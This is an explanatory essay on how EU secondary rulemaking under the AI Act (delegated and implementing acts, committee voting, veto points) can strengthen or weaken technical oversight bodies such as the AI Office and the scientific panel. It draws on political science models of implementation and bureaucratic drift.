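# How Rulemaking After Legislation Reshapes Technical AI Oversight Bodies

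## What an AI law leaves to be decided after it is adopted

Article 68 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the European Commission (the EU's executive) to set up a panel of independent scientific experts. The panel mainly helps the Commission enforce the Act on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Act itself settles much about the panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, an online copy of the provision, each expert must have up-to-date expertise in AI, be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests. The experts' tasks include warning of systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models could spread across the EU), helping to develop evaluation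 methods, and advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class.

Article 68 of the AI Act does not say how many experts sit on the panel, how long they serve, or how many must agree before it issues an alert. The Commission had to settle such details in a separate legal act, including how the panel issues alerts and how it asks the Commission's staff for help. The Commission adopted that act in 2025 and appointed the experts in June 2026. Someone who had read only the AI Act would have known what the panel was for, but not whether it would be a serious check on AI companies or a group that officials occasionally asked for advice.

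Legislatures routinely leave matters to be decided after a law is adopted. The main law, which EU lawyers call the basic act, is the one the legislature passes, here the AI Act. Secondary rules are binding rules that an executive or agency later makes under the main law. The EU has two kinds. With a delegated act, the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of the main law, and either the European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers sit, can veto it. With an implementing act, the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying the law, usually after a committee of member states has voted on the draft. Article 68 of the AI Act calls for an implementing act.

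A technical oversight body is a public body that uses specialist knowledge to test, assess or advise on a technology. Its technical mandate consists of the tasks, powers and independence that the main law gives it. A veto point is any step in a procedure at which someone can block a measure, delay it or demand changes. Implementation drift is the gap between what a main law set out to do and what its later rules and practice do. Drift need not come from bad faith or weaken the body.

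### The bodies under the AI Act

The AI Office, which does most of the enforcement work on general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, though people often take it for a separate EU agency. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines it as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI, and wherever the Act mentions the AI Office it means the Commission. Unlike ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office has no founding regulation or management board of its own.

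That definition refers to the European Commission's earlier *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The Commission issued it on its own authority, weeks after negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act and before the Act was formally adopted. It placed the Office inside its department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, under that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. Under a footnote, the Office does not count as a "European Office", a category in the EU's financial rules for administrative structures with cross-cutting tasks. Its staff are officials who already work on the subject in the department or whom the department can redeploy, "in the light of budgetary constraints", and its operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for digital technology. The decision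 also contains a remark that the Commission may revise it once the Act is law. So the Commission can reorganise the Office without asking Parliament or the Council to reopen the AI Act.

In December 2025, while negotiating amendments that would give the AI Office more to supervise, member states asked whether it would be independent enough and whether it would become an agency. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation to a Council working group, argues that the Office's form does not need to change because the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws itself. It adds that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority (the type of national body that polices products on the market) without being one, so the independence requirements for those authorities do not apply to the Office.

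This reading of the text is hard to fault, and the EU treaties do oblige the Commission as a whole to act independently of governments and other outside bodies. But it does not fully address the worry, because under the 2024 decision the Office must also support the accelerated development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. Officials who both promote and police an industry have to trade one task against the other, and they do so inside a department whose leadership sets their priorities.

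The AI Board consists of one representative per member state, one of whom chairs it. The AI Office runs its secretariat and attends without a vote, as the European Commission's *Article 65* sets out. The Board coordinates and advises, including on drafts of secondary rules, according to the European Commission.

The AI Committee also consists of member-state representatives, but its role is to vote on the Commission's draft implementing acts. A short provision, published online as Springlex's *Article 98 Committee procedure*, places it under the EU's general regulation on how member states control the Commission's use of implementing powers. The Commission had to submit its draft rules for the scientific panel to this committee.

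The scientific panel now has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, whether models can still be monitored, and AI that improves itself. The advisory forum is much broader, with 174 members whom the Commission picked from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. It advises the Commission and the Board on the Act in general.

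National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, as distinct from the models those systems are built on. Each member state had to designate at least one authority by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. On 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu, which tracks the designations, rated their status as clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six.

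The Act also takes effect in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties of model providers and the governance chapter, which includes Article 68, applied from 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 113*. The Commission's power to enforce the model duties followed on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, so model providers had legal duties for ten months before the panel had any members. The harm was probably limited, since the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. But the AI Office was already holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies, without the panel's advice.

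### Five features that later rules can alter

How much a technical oversight body can do depends on five features of its design. A later rule can change any of them. They also allow comparison between an AI panel in Brussels and other bodies, such as a committee of toxicologists or a financial supervisor.

1. Who sits on it. Legislators can write down the qualifications and still leave the size of the body and the choice of people to someone else. Article 68 protects the panel's independence from AI companies, but the Commission selects the experts and, after consulting the AI Board, fixes their number. It appointed them for 24 months with the possibility of renewal, and it took at most three nationals from any one country. Renewable terms deserve some attention, because a member who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy whoever grants it.

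2. What it can start on its own. Some bodies may speak only when somebody asks them. The advisory forum provides opinions at the request of the Board or the Commission, and the scientific panel supports market surveillance authorities "at their request". On systemic risks from general-purpose models, by contrast, the panel can raise the alarm unprompted. This is the strongest power in Article 68, and the legislators left the conditions for using it to the implementing act.

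3. What it can see. National authorities can get at a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains. The AI Office can request information from the provider of a model and access to the model itself for evaluations. Article 68 contains no such right for the panel. Its members can ask the AI Office for assistance, on terms that the implementing act sets, so what they can learn about a particular model depends heavily on a secondary rule.

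4. What its findings oblige others to do. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model, the European Commission notes in its guidance on enforcement. The panel can advise. Between an order and a piece of advice there is a useful middle form, the duty to answer. Under amendments of July 2026, a national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to announce that it will act or give its reasons for not acting. A sentence of that kind is easy to add to a rule and easy to leave out, and it makes a good deal of difference to whether anyone can ignore the adviser.

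5. What staff and money it has. Member states must give their authorities adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and must report on those resources to the Commission every two years, as the European Commission's *Article 70* records. The original Act contained no matching promise in its article on the AI Office. Legislators added one in 2026, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the yearly budget still decides how much the Office actually gets.

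The AI Office's staffing shows why the last of these matters. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported in 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A report by the policy group Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models alone by 2030. The two figures are not fully comparable, since some of the other 100 staff may also supervise models, but the gap is large. The European Commission estimated in December 2025 that it would need 53 more full-time posts for the additional task of supervising certain AI systems, 15 of which it could fill by moving people internally. It estimated that the member states would need 117 posts between them to do the same work. That estimate favours centralising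 the work, but it came from the institution that stood to gain the powers.

The features depend on one another, so a change to one can have a larger effect than it appears to. A right to read source code is of little use to an authority that employs nobody able to read it. The panel would struggle to write a convincing alert about a model it knows only from the company's press releases, so a rule that cut its access to information would also weaken its ability to issue alerts, even if the wording on alerts stayed the same.

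### Adaptation or erosion

If a later rule does change one of these features, one view is that the system is working as intended. Legislators cannot foresee where AI will be in three years, and the purpose of the delegated powers, as stated in the recital, is to ensure that the framework "can be adapted where necessary". The powers are also subject to political control. Under Article 97, as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's page *Chapter XI*, the Commission received its delegated powers for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on them at least nine months before that period ends. The powers then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. For implementing acts, the member states vote in committee.

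Parliament and the Council can also amend the main law. They did so with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, using the same legislative procedure that produced the AI Act. Amendments made this way have as strong a democratic basis as the original text. They can also strengthen an oversight body, as the 2026 amendments did by giving the AI Office detailed inspection and fining powers over the AI systems it supervises.

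The opposing view is that the later steps gradually weaken what the legislature enacted, often without anyone having to argue for this openly. The best example is the same Omnibus, in which Parliament and the Council postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights) by more than a year. Their reasons included missing technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities. But national governments, which sit in the Council, were responsible for setting up those authorities. Some of them missed the main law's deadline for doing so and then voted on whether the resulting delay justified a further one. Defenders of the postponement can fairly reply that companies should not have to comply with rules whose standards do not exist yet, but this does less to excuse the governments.

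Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Later rules can erode only what the legislature definitely decided, and on many of the five features it decided very little. Article 68 contains no threshold for alerts, so a strict threshold in the implementing act contradicts no enacted rule. It could still defeat the purpose of having a panel that can warn the AI Office, if members could hardly ever reach it. Calling such a rule drift requires an argument from the law's purpose as well as its wording, and that purpose is often a compromise that the negotiators read differently.

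Who made the change also matters. If Parliament and the Council vote in public to halve a panel's budget, voters can at least find out who was responsible. A department can weaken the panel just as much by leaving posts empty, and there may be no vote to look up.

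## Why the steps after adoption can change what a law does

Implementation is political scientists' term for the period between a law's passage and its effects. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn define it as beginning only after the legislature has passed the law and committed the money. For much of the twentieth century, scholars treated implementation as mere administration, assuming the politics was already over. A failed project in California did much to change their minds.

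### Seventy approvals in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, announced a $23 million project in Oakland to create 3,000 jobs, mainly for the long-term unemployed. Under one part of the plan, the Port of Oakland would build a hangar and lease it to the airline World Airways, which would hire local people in return. Hardly anyone opposed this. By the early 1970s the agency had spent about $10 million, and the project had produced perhaps 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed.

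The training scheme for the new workers needed the consent of the airline, the EDA, units in two other federal departments and a California state agency. Talks ran for nearly two years, until one of the federal departments refused in 1968. Meanwhile, the Port had asked the EDA to cover a cost overrun of nearly $5 million. The EDA tried to use the request to get firmer hiring promises from the airline, and construction stalled.

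In *Implementation* (1984; first edition 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky blamed no villain for this and found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" (quoted in *The EDA in Oakland*, O'Toole's 2011 review essay on the book). They counted about 70 agreements that the project needed and asked how likely it was that all of them would be reached. If each agreement is reached with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all n is pⁿ.

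| Chance that each approval succeeds | Chance that all 70 succeed | Approvals needed to push the overall chance below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 | 4 |

Even if every participant is 99% likely to agree, the project fails about half the time. At 95%, it almost always fails.

Many government programmes work despite this result. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that approvals are seldom independent and seldom limited to one attempt. Promoters of a programme can ask again after a refusal, bundle several approvals into one package, or start with people whose consent will lead others to agree. Suppose every approver is 95% likely to agree and, after a refusal, will consider the request once more with the same odds. Each approval then succeeds with probability 0.9975, and the chance that all 70 succeed rises from 3% to 84%.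 If the 70 approvals are instead bundled into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the chance that all succeed is 60%.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and argued that the formula fits only one special case of implementation. That seems right. The formula is a poor forecasting tool, though it is still a good reminder that small hurdles add up.

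It also treats every approval as a yes or no, which matters more for oversight bodies. Bowen's list of tactics includes cutting the policy down, and approvers often make that a condition of their consent. In Oakland, World Airways objected to any clause that would let the EDA reclaim its money if the airline failed to hire enough people, and would agree only to put a hiring plan in the contract. The table above counts this approval as a success, even though the EDA lost its means of enforcement.

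### Veto points and veto players

How much an approver can extract depends partly on the procedure. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, compared how doctors in Sweden, France and Switzerland tried to stop national health insurance and controls on their incomes. In 1929 all three governments did no more than subsidise voluntary insurance. By 1970 Swiss politicians had repeatedly failed to enact national insurance, France had introduced it along with fee controls, and Sweden had put every hospital doctor on a salary.

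Doctors were scarcer in Sweden than in France or Switzerland, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 against 940 and 710, and well over 90% of Swedish doctors belonged to a single association, so they were not the weakest as a group. French doctors had rival unions that together covered at most about 60% of the profession. Immergut argues that the power to veto lay in the political system rather than the profession. Swedish governments had secure majorities in both houses of parliament, so doctors had no way to get a cabinet decision reversed. In France under the Fourth Republic (1946 to 1958), governments had no stable majority, and doctors could work through members of parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum.

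Three countries are a small sample, and a veto point matters only if someone uses it. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary in the 2000s, argues that the opposition's ability to block a government through veto points depends on how stable relations are between parties and between parties and voters.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, focuses on people rather than the places in a procedure that Immergut examines. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each group becomes more united internally. Tsebelis measures how hard change is by the range of proposals that all veto players would prefer to the current policy. If that range is small, only small changes are possible. He takes no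 side on whether this is good, since people who like the current policy will want it to be hard to change.

Counting the places where a decision can be blocked (veto points) can give a different answer from counting who can block it (veto players). National governments vote on EU laws in the Council and again on draft implementing acts in the AI Committee, so largely the same players occupy both veto points. Parliament can block the law but has no vote in the committee. Counting only veto points would make the second stage look like an additional safeguard, even though one of the law's two makers has lost its veto.

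Both lists are harder to draw up than they look. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, names three problems: identifying the relevant players, showing that players in different systems are equivalent, and establishing what they want. The third is especially difficult in rulemaking, because officials bargaining over a draft have good reasons to misstate their positions.

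### Why legislators write procedures for agencies

Legislators know that an agency may depart from what they agreed. They can watch it themselves, which takes time, or they can make it easy for the people the law should benefit to complain, which political scientists compare to installing fire alarms. But complaints help only if legislators can then correct the agency, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) that they often cannot. Once the agency has acted, its version is the current policy, and at least one party to the original deal may prefer that version and so refuse to help restore what the others wanted.

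So legislators have to bind the agency before it acts, and one way is to set its procedures. They can decide whom the agency must consult, what evidence it needs, who bears the burden of proof and who may challenge the result. On this view, procedure is part of the bargain because it helps the groups that won in the legislature keep winning later, even if no legislator is paying attention. The main example in McCubbins and colleagues' article is American air pollution law. In 1970 Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency make rules with few formalities. In 1977, after long debate, it required the agency to keep a more elaborate written record and explain the basis of its decisions more clearly.

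The AI Act's scientific panel can issue alerts that work somewhat like a fire alarm, but they go to the Commission's AI Office rather than to the legislators who passed the Act. An alert may lead to an investigation of a company, but it is a weak way to tell Parliament that the Commission has strayed from what legislators intended.

It is doubtful that procedure controls agencies as well as the theory requires. Steven Balla tested the idea in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), using a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, pays to doctors. The agency in charge had to publish its draft and take comments, and it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. Balla concludes that this procedure did not work as an instrument of control, but not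 that Congress had little influence. A single fee reform cannot settle the matter, but consultation on draft rules is among the most common safeguards, and here it helped the side that had lost in the legislature.

Opponents of an agency also help to design it. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups that cannot prevent an agency will bargain for features that make it slow or weak, such as divided authority, heavy procedures and easy appeals. One of his cases is workplace safety, where Congress in 1970 gave standards and inspections to the Labor Department, research to an institute in a different department, and appeals to an independent commission. An agency's supporters can weaken it as well. They fear that opponents will one day run it, so they bind it with detailed rules that a hostile head could not easily bend, and those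 rules also constrain a sympathetic one.

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle discussed this fear of successors in a 1989 commentary on McCubbins and colleagues. Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency moves away from what the enacting coalition agreed. Coalitional drift, as Shepsle later named it, occurs when the coalition itself changes, usually after an election, and the new majority pushes the agency away from the old agreement. Protecting against one tends to increase exposure to the other. If politicians keep close control of an agency, its officials cannot move far from the agreement, but the next majority inherits the same controls. A law that makes the agency independent leaves the next majority little power over it, but also makes it hard for anyone to correct the agency if it drifts. The AI Office is close to the first case, because both the current Commission and later ones can steer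 it easily.

Political scientists distinguish both kinds of drift from slack, in which officials do less work or do it badly. An office may appear to have changed its policy when it is only short of staff.

### Change without a new law

Jacob Hacker uses "drift" in a narrower sense. Rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them does, and the people who could update them fail to do so or choose not to. Suppose a law defines the most dangerous AI models by the amount of computing power developers used to train them. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, the law will cover fewer and fewer dangerous models even though its text is unchanged.

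James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), describe drift alongside other slow forms of change. In layering, legislators add new rules to old ones. The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI did this by giving the AI Office additional powers over AI systems. Layering can strengthen a body, or leave it too little time for its original task if its staff does not grow. In conversion, the rules stay the same but the people in charge use them for a new purpose. For instance, officials could convert a panel of independent experts by sending it so many requests for advice that its members had no time to look for risks themselves.

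Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where opponents can easily block a formal change and officials have wide discretion in applying the rules. They expect layering where opponents can block change but officials have little discretion, and conversion where officials have discretion but nobody can block them. The AI Act does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Amending it takes both Parliament and the Council, which suggests drift, yet they amended it within two years of its entry into force. The Commission can also make some changes that far fewer people can block.

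Health policy offers some evidence that less visible changes can matter more than major reforms. Comparing Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, Hacker (2004) found that large structural reforms had surprisingly modest effects, while major shifts often came about through scattered, local adjustments to cost control. He called this pattern "reform without change and change without reform". Much of what happened to patients and doctors in those countries was therefore not apparent from legislation alone.

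### A model of how strict the rule will be

A small numerical model, based on the reasoning of McCubbins and colleagues, makes the argument about control more exact. It scores a rule by how much inspectors may see of a company's AI model, from 0 (only what the company publishes) to 100 (everything). Each participant has a favourite point on this scale and likes a rule less the further it is from that point.

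Parliament's preferred score is 80 and the Council's is 40. They have agreed on a law at 70. The Council accepted this because 70 is 30 points from its preferred score, while having no law would score 0, which is 40 points away.

The law leaves the details to the executive, which prefers 45 and writes a rule at 45. Both chambers would have to agree on a new law to change that rule. The Council would reject anything stricter and Parliament would reject anything laxer, so the rule stays at 45. The same is true of every rule between 40 and 80. An executive that preferred 75 could write a rule at 75, stricter than the law, and the Council could not undo it.

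If the executive writes a rule below 40, it can expect both chambers to respond with a stricter law. Suppose the rule is at 35. The Council prefers 40, so it will not vote for anything above 45, which is as far from 40 as 35 is. The new law therefore ends up between 40 and 45. Parliament does not get its 70 back, although nobody has changed their mind since agreeing to it. McCubbins and colleagues reach the same result with the House, the Senate and the President, and with two policy questions instead of one.

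If a committee whose favourite is 60 must also approve the executive's draft, what it will accept depends on what happens if it votes no. If the law sets no fallback, a rejection leaves the score at 0, which is 60 points from the committee's favourite. A rule at 45 is only 15 points away, so the committee accepts it and the outcome stays the same. The AI Act's scientific panel is an example, because without an implementing act there would have been no panel.

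Tsebelis suggests the term "default solution" for whatever applies when the players fail to agree. Suppose the main law contains a default rule of 70, which applies if no secondary rule is ready in time. If the committee votes no, it now gets an outcome 10 points from its favourite, so it accepts only drafts between 50 and 70. The executive still prefers 45, but the committee would reject that, so the executive offers 50. The model assumes that the committee votes yes when it is indifferent, as it is at 50. The result is five points stricter, although the committee's membership and voting rule have not changed.

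| Default rule | Drafts the committee accepts | Draft the executive offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 45 |
| 50 | 50 to 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 only | 60 |
| 70 | 50 to 70 | 50 |
| 80 | 40 to 80 | 45 |

In the last row, the executive gets the 45 it wanted, even though a default of 80 looks like the strongest protection for inspectors. The committee dislikes 80 so much that it would accept anything down to 40 to avoid it. In this model, the default that works best is the one the committee would have chosen. Legislators who write a default to punish delay should therefore check which side it would hurt.

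The model leaves out a lot, including uncertainty about what each side wants. A real executive has to guess what the committee will accept, and if it fears an embarrassing rejection, it may offer 55 when 50 would have been enough. The committee may also guess wrong about what the executive would settle for.

The model also leaves out expertise. The executive usually understands its own draft better than the committee does, and a rule that national officials score at 55 for strictness may turn out to be a 45 in practice. But expertise can also justify a departure from the law. If specialists discover that inspectors learn little from full access to an AI system but a lot from a narrower set of tests, a rule with a lower score could give better oversight. The model cannot account for this because its participants care about strictness and not about results.

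If the text of the law clearly required 70, a court could annul a rule that set 45, provided that somebody with the right to sue did so. The executive is therefore limited to choices the text leaves open, but many technical laws leave a lot open. For example, a court would have little text against which to judge the threshold for the scientific panel's alerts.

Lobbying changes which rules the committee and the executive favour. If the default is 70 and companies persuade the committee to favour 58 instead of 60, it will accept a rule of 46, which is four points laxer than before. If campaigners instead move the committee from 60 to 65, the rule rises from 50 to 60. With no default, neither side would gain anything from lobbying this committee, and both would do better to lobby the executive.

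Finally, the participants in the model meet only once. McCubbins and colleagues say that their result depends on this, and that more complicated patterns can arise when the same people deal with one another repeatedly. Parliament cannot undo the rule at 45, but it votes every year on the EU budget and will negotiate with the Commission over other laws. The Commission might therefore decide against 45 to keep Parliament's goodwill.

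## How EU delegated and implementing acts are made and who can block them

The European Parliament's power over a Commission rule depends mainly on which of two procedures the main law prescribes. Parliament can veto a delegated act, but it can only protest against an implementing act. National governments can block either, but only with a large majority, which is much harder to assemble than the minority that can stop a new law in the Council.

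Legislators choose a procedure each time they hand over a power, and they often disagree about which one to use. According to Gijs Jan Brandsma and Jens Blom-Hansen's *Controlling the EU Executive?* (2017), the Council tends to prefer implementing acts, on which national officials vote, while Parliament tends to prefer delegated acts, which it can veto.

### Delegated acts and the compute threshold

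Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts. The main law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power, and only Parliament and the Council can decide the law's essential elements. The treaty does not define "essential". In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under an older procedure with a similar limit. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and detain people on board, and the court held that this involved political choices that only the legislature could make.

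Important material can still count as non-essential. The European Commission's *Article 97*, an online text of the AI Act's rules on delegated acts, lists powers to adopt such acts in ten of the Act's articles. Legislators added two of these powers in July 2026. One concerns AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the amendments, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it will relax for these products because their own rules protect people at least as well. The requirements it could relax include risk management, data quality and human oversight. Legislators required that the overall level of protection not fall, but left the Commission to decide what satisfies that condition.

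The power in Article 51(3) affects the AI Office more directly. A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold to the class, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The AI Office gives these providers more attention than any other companies under the Act.

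The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act to keep it in step with the state of the art. Cheaper computing power is a reason to raise it, because more developers cross the threshold each year and the AI Office has more models to watch with the same staff. But more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The 2026 amendments kept the Commission's power to change the threshold. Unlike the new power on product rules, it has no deadline, and neither Parliament nor the Council can make the Commission use it.

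The usual view is that the computing-power threshold, despite its influence, is not an essential element. On this view, legislators made the political choice when they decided that models with high-impact capabilities need stricter supervision, and computing power is only a rough way to identify those models. This reasoning works well for a modest adjustment. If the Commission raised the threshold a thousandfold, so that hardly any model crossed it, the change would be difficult to defend as a technical update, and Parliament or a member state could ask the Court to annul it. The stated purpose of the power also limits the reasons the Commission can give. It could not cite a staff shortage at the AI Office, for example, because that is not a development in the state of the art.

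To raise the threshold to 10^26, the Commission would first have to consult experts designated by the member states, though these experts do not vote. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings, according to the recital on Hannes Snellman's page. The Commission then adopts the act and notifies both chambers, which have three months to object. Either chamber can extend this period by three months. If neither objects, the act enters into force, and it can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

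The voting thresholds for an objection are high. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so an objection backed by 350 votes to 250 fails. Because the Council is not acting on a Commission proposal, it needs a reinforced qualified majority, which is at least 72% of the member states (20 out of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against the objection. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, so the Council cannot object if none of the three votes to do so.

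Objectors must also accept or reject the act as a whole. A member of Parliament who would accept a threshold of 10^26 but dislikes a new benchmark in the same act cannot strike out the benchmark. A successful veto leaves the existing text in force, so the threshold would stay at 10^25. This suits anyone content with that threshold but does little for someone who wants a lower one, because a veto can only block changes.

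Either chamber can revoke the Commission's power at any time by the same majority. The revocation normally takes effect the day after its publication, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. If the Commission had already moved the threshold once, Parliament could therefore stop it from doing so again, but the first change would stand. Parliament can also let the power lapse if it opposes the automatic renewal by about the end of April 2029.

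In July 2019 the Council vetoed a delegated act on how vehicles communicate with each other, which Parliament had let through a few months before. Critics thought the act favoured a Wi-Fi technology over mobile networks. Either chamber can also block a Commission measure under the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, an older procedure that survives in some laws, but they seldom do. According to the European Commission's annual report, *Working of committees in 2023* (2024), the Commission adopted 57 measures this way in 2023 and Parliament opposed one. In 2022 the Commission adopted 68, and neither chamber opposed any.

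### Implementing acts and the AI Committee

Member states normally carry out EU law themselves, and under Article 291 of the same treaty the Commission steps in only where they need uniform conditions. The treaty therefore gives the member states, not Parliament, control over how the Commission uses this power.

An implementing act may do less than a delegated act. In February 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a tax case involving Fenix International that implementing acts may specify what the main law already contains. According to the European Commission's summary of the judgment, they may not amend or supplement that law, even in non-essential elements. Under this test, the rules for the scientific panel could set how many experts must support an alert, because Article 68 of the AI Act asks the Commission to set the conditions for alerts. The rules could not let the experts fine companies.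 The test is less useful for judging how strict the conditions may be, because Article 68 contains no threshold to compare them with.

Article 98 of the AI Act, which Springlex reproduces from the EU's Official Journal, sets out the procedure in two paragraphs. One sets up the AI Committee, and the other applies Article 5 of the EU's general regulation on such committees. Some other EU laws have a third paragraph that bars the Commission from adopting a draft if the committee delivers no opinion, but the AI Act does not. INNOQ's *Article 96*, an unofficial online version, misnumbers the article and wrongly adds this third paragraph, which makes the AI Committee appear more powerful than it is.

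The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), often called the Comitology Regulation, sets out the committee procedure. The Commission normally sends its draft to the committee at least 14 days before a meeting. A Commission official chairs the meeting but does not vote. Until the committee delivers its opinion, members can suggest amendments and the chair can present new versions. The chair must look for a solution with the widest possible support and explain how members' suggestions were taken into account. In justified cases, the chair can consult the committee in writing instead. Silence then counts as consent, but any member can end the written procedure, which forces a meeting.

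The committee votes by the Council's ordinary qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states (15 out of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. The vote can end in three ways:

- Positive opinion: a qualified majority supports the draft, and the Commission must adopt it.
- Negative opinion: a qualified majority opposes the draft, and the Commission may not adopt it.
- No opinion: neither side has a qualified majority. The Commission may adopt the draft, subject to some exceptions.

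The committee differs most from the Council in the last outcome. When the Council votes on a new law, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can defeat it. In the committee, the same group can only prevent a positive opinion, after which the Commission can usually go ahead anyway.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, estimated the EU's population at about 450 million on 1 January 2025. Germany had 83.6 million people (18.6%), France 68.6 million (15.2%), Italy 58.9 million (13.1%), Spain 49.1 million (10.9%) and Poland 36.5 million (8.1%). Malta, the smallest member, had 0.6 million. The votes in this table are invented examples in which every government votes for or against.

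| Governments voting against | States in favour | Population in favour | Result | What the Commission may do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53% | Positive opinion | It must adopt the draft |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 53% | No opinion | It may adopt the draft |
| The 14 smallest states | 13 | 88% | No opinion, with most states opposed | It may not adopt the draft yet |
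| The five largest and ten smallest states | 12 | 28% | Negative opinion | It may not adopt the draft yet |

In the first row, the supporters fall well short of 65% of the population. The draft still gets a positive opinion because only three states oppose it, and the treaty then treats the qualified majority as reached. If Malta, with 0.1% of the population, joins them, the draft loses its positive opinion. But the Commission may still adopt it, so the four governments gain little.

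The 14 smallest states have less than 12% of the EU's population, but they can do more to block a draft than Germany, France, Italy and Malta can. They form a simple majority of the committee's members, and the Commission may not adopt a draft that such a majority opposes, even if there is no formal negative opinion. There are two other cases in which the Commission may not adopt a draft if the committee gives no opinion. The first is when the main law says so, which the AI Act does not. The second is when the draft concerns taxation, financial services, certain trade safeguards, or "the protection of the health or safety of humans, animals or plants".

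None of these bars is final. The Commission can submit an amended draft to the same committee within two months, or submit the original to the appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives and uses the same majorities. If it delivers no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the draft. So if the 14 smallest states voted against a draft in both committees, they would delay it but not defeat it. The coalition in the last row could defeat it if it held together.

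A government that wants to stop an implementing act for good needs 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population to vote against it. Five large countries could meet the population threshold, but they would still need ten more governments to oppose the Commission openly. Abstaining is easier for officials whose ministers disagree at home, and abstentions count towards neither side.

### Does the health and safety exception cover AI?

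The AI Act is partly a health and safety law. *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives a high level of protection of health and safety as part of the Act's purpose. The definition of systemic risk on artificialintelligenceact.eu also refers to negative effects on public health and safety. So on a broad reading, the exception would cover anything the Commission adopts under the Act, including the rules for the panel that warns about such risks.

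That reading goes too far. The exception depends on what the implementing act concerns, which the main law's general purpose does not settle. The European Union's regulation lists "security and safety" separately from the health or safety of humans among the fields that call for the examination procedure. Of these two, the exception includes only the health or safety of humans. A measure to make AI systems harder to hack could improve security without directly concerning anyone's physical safety.

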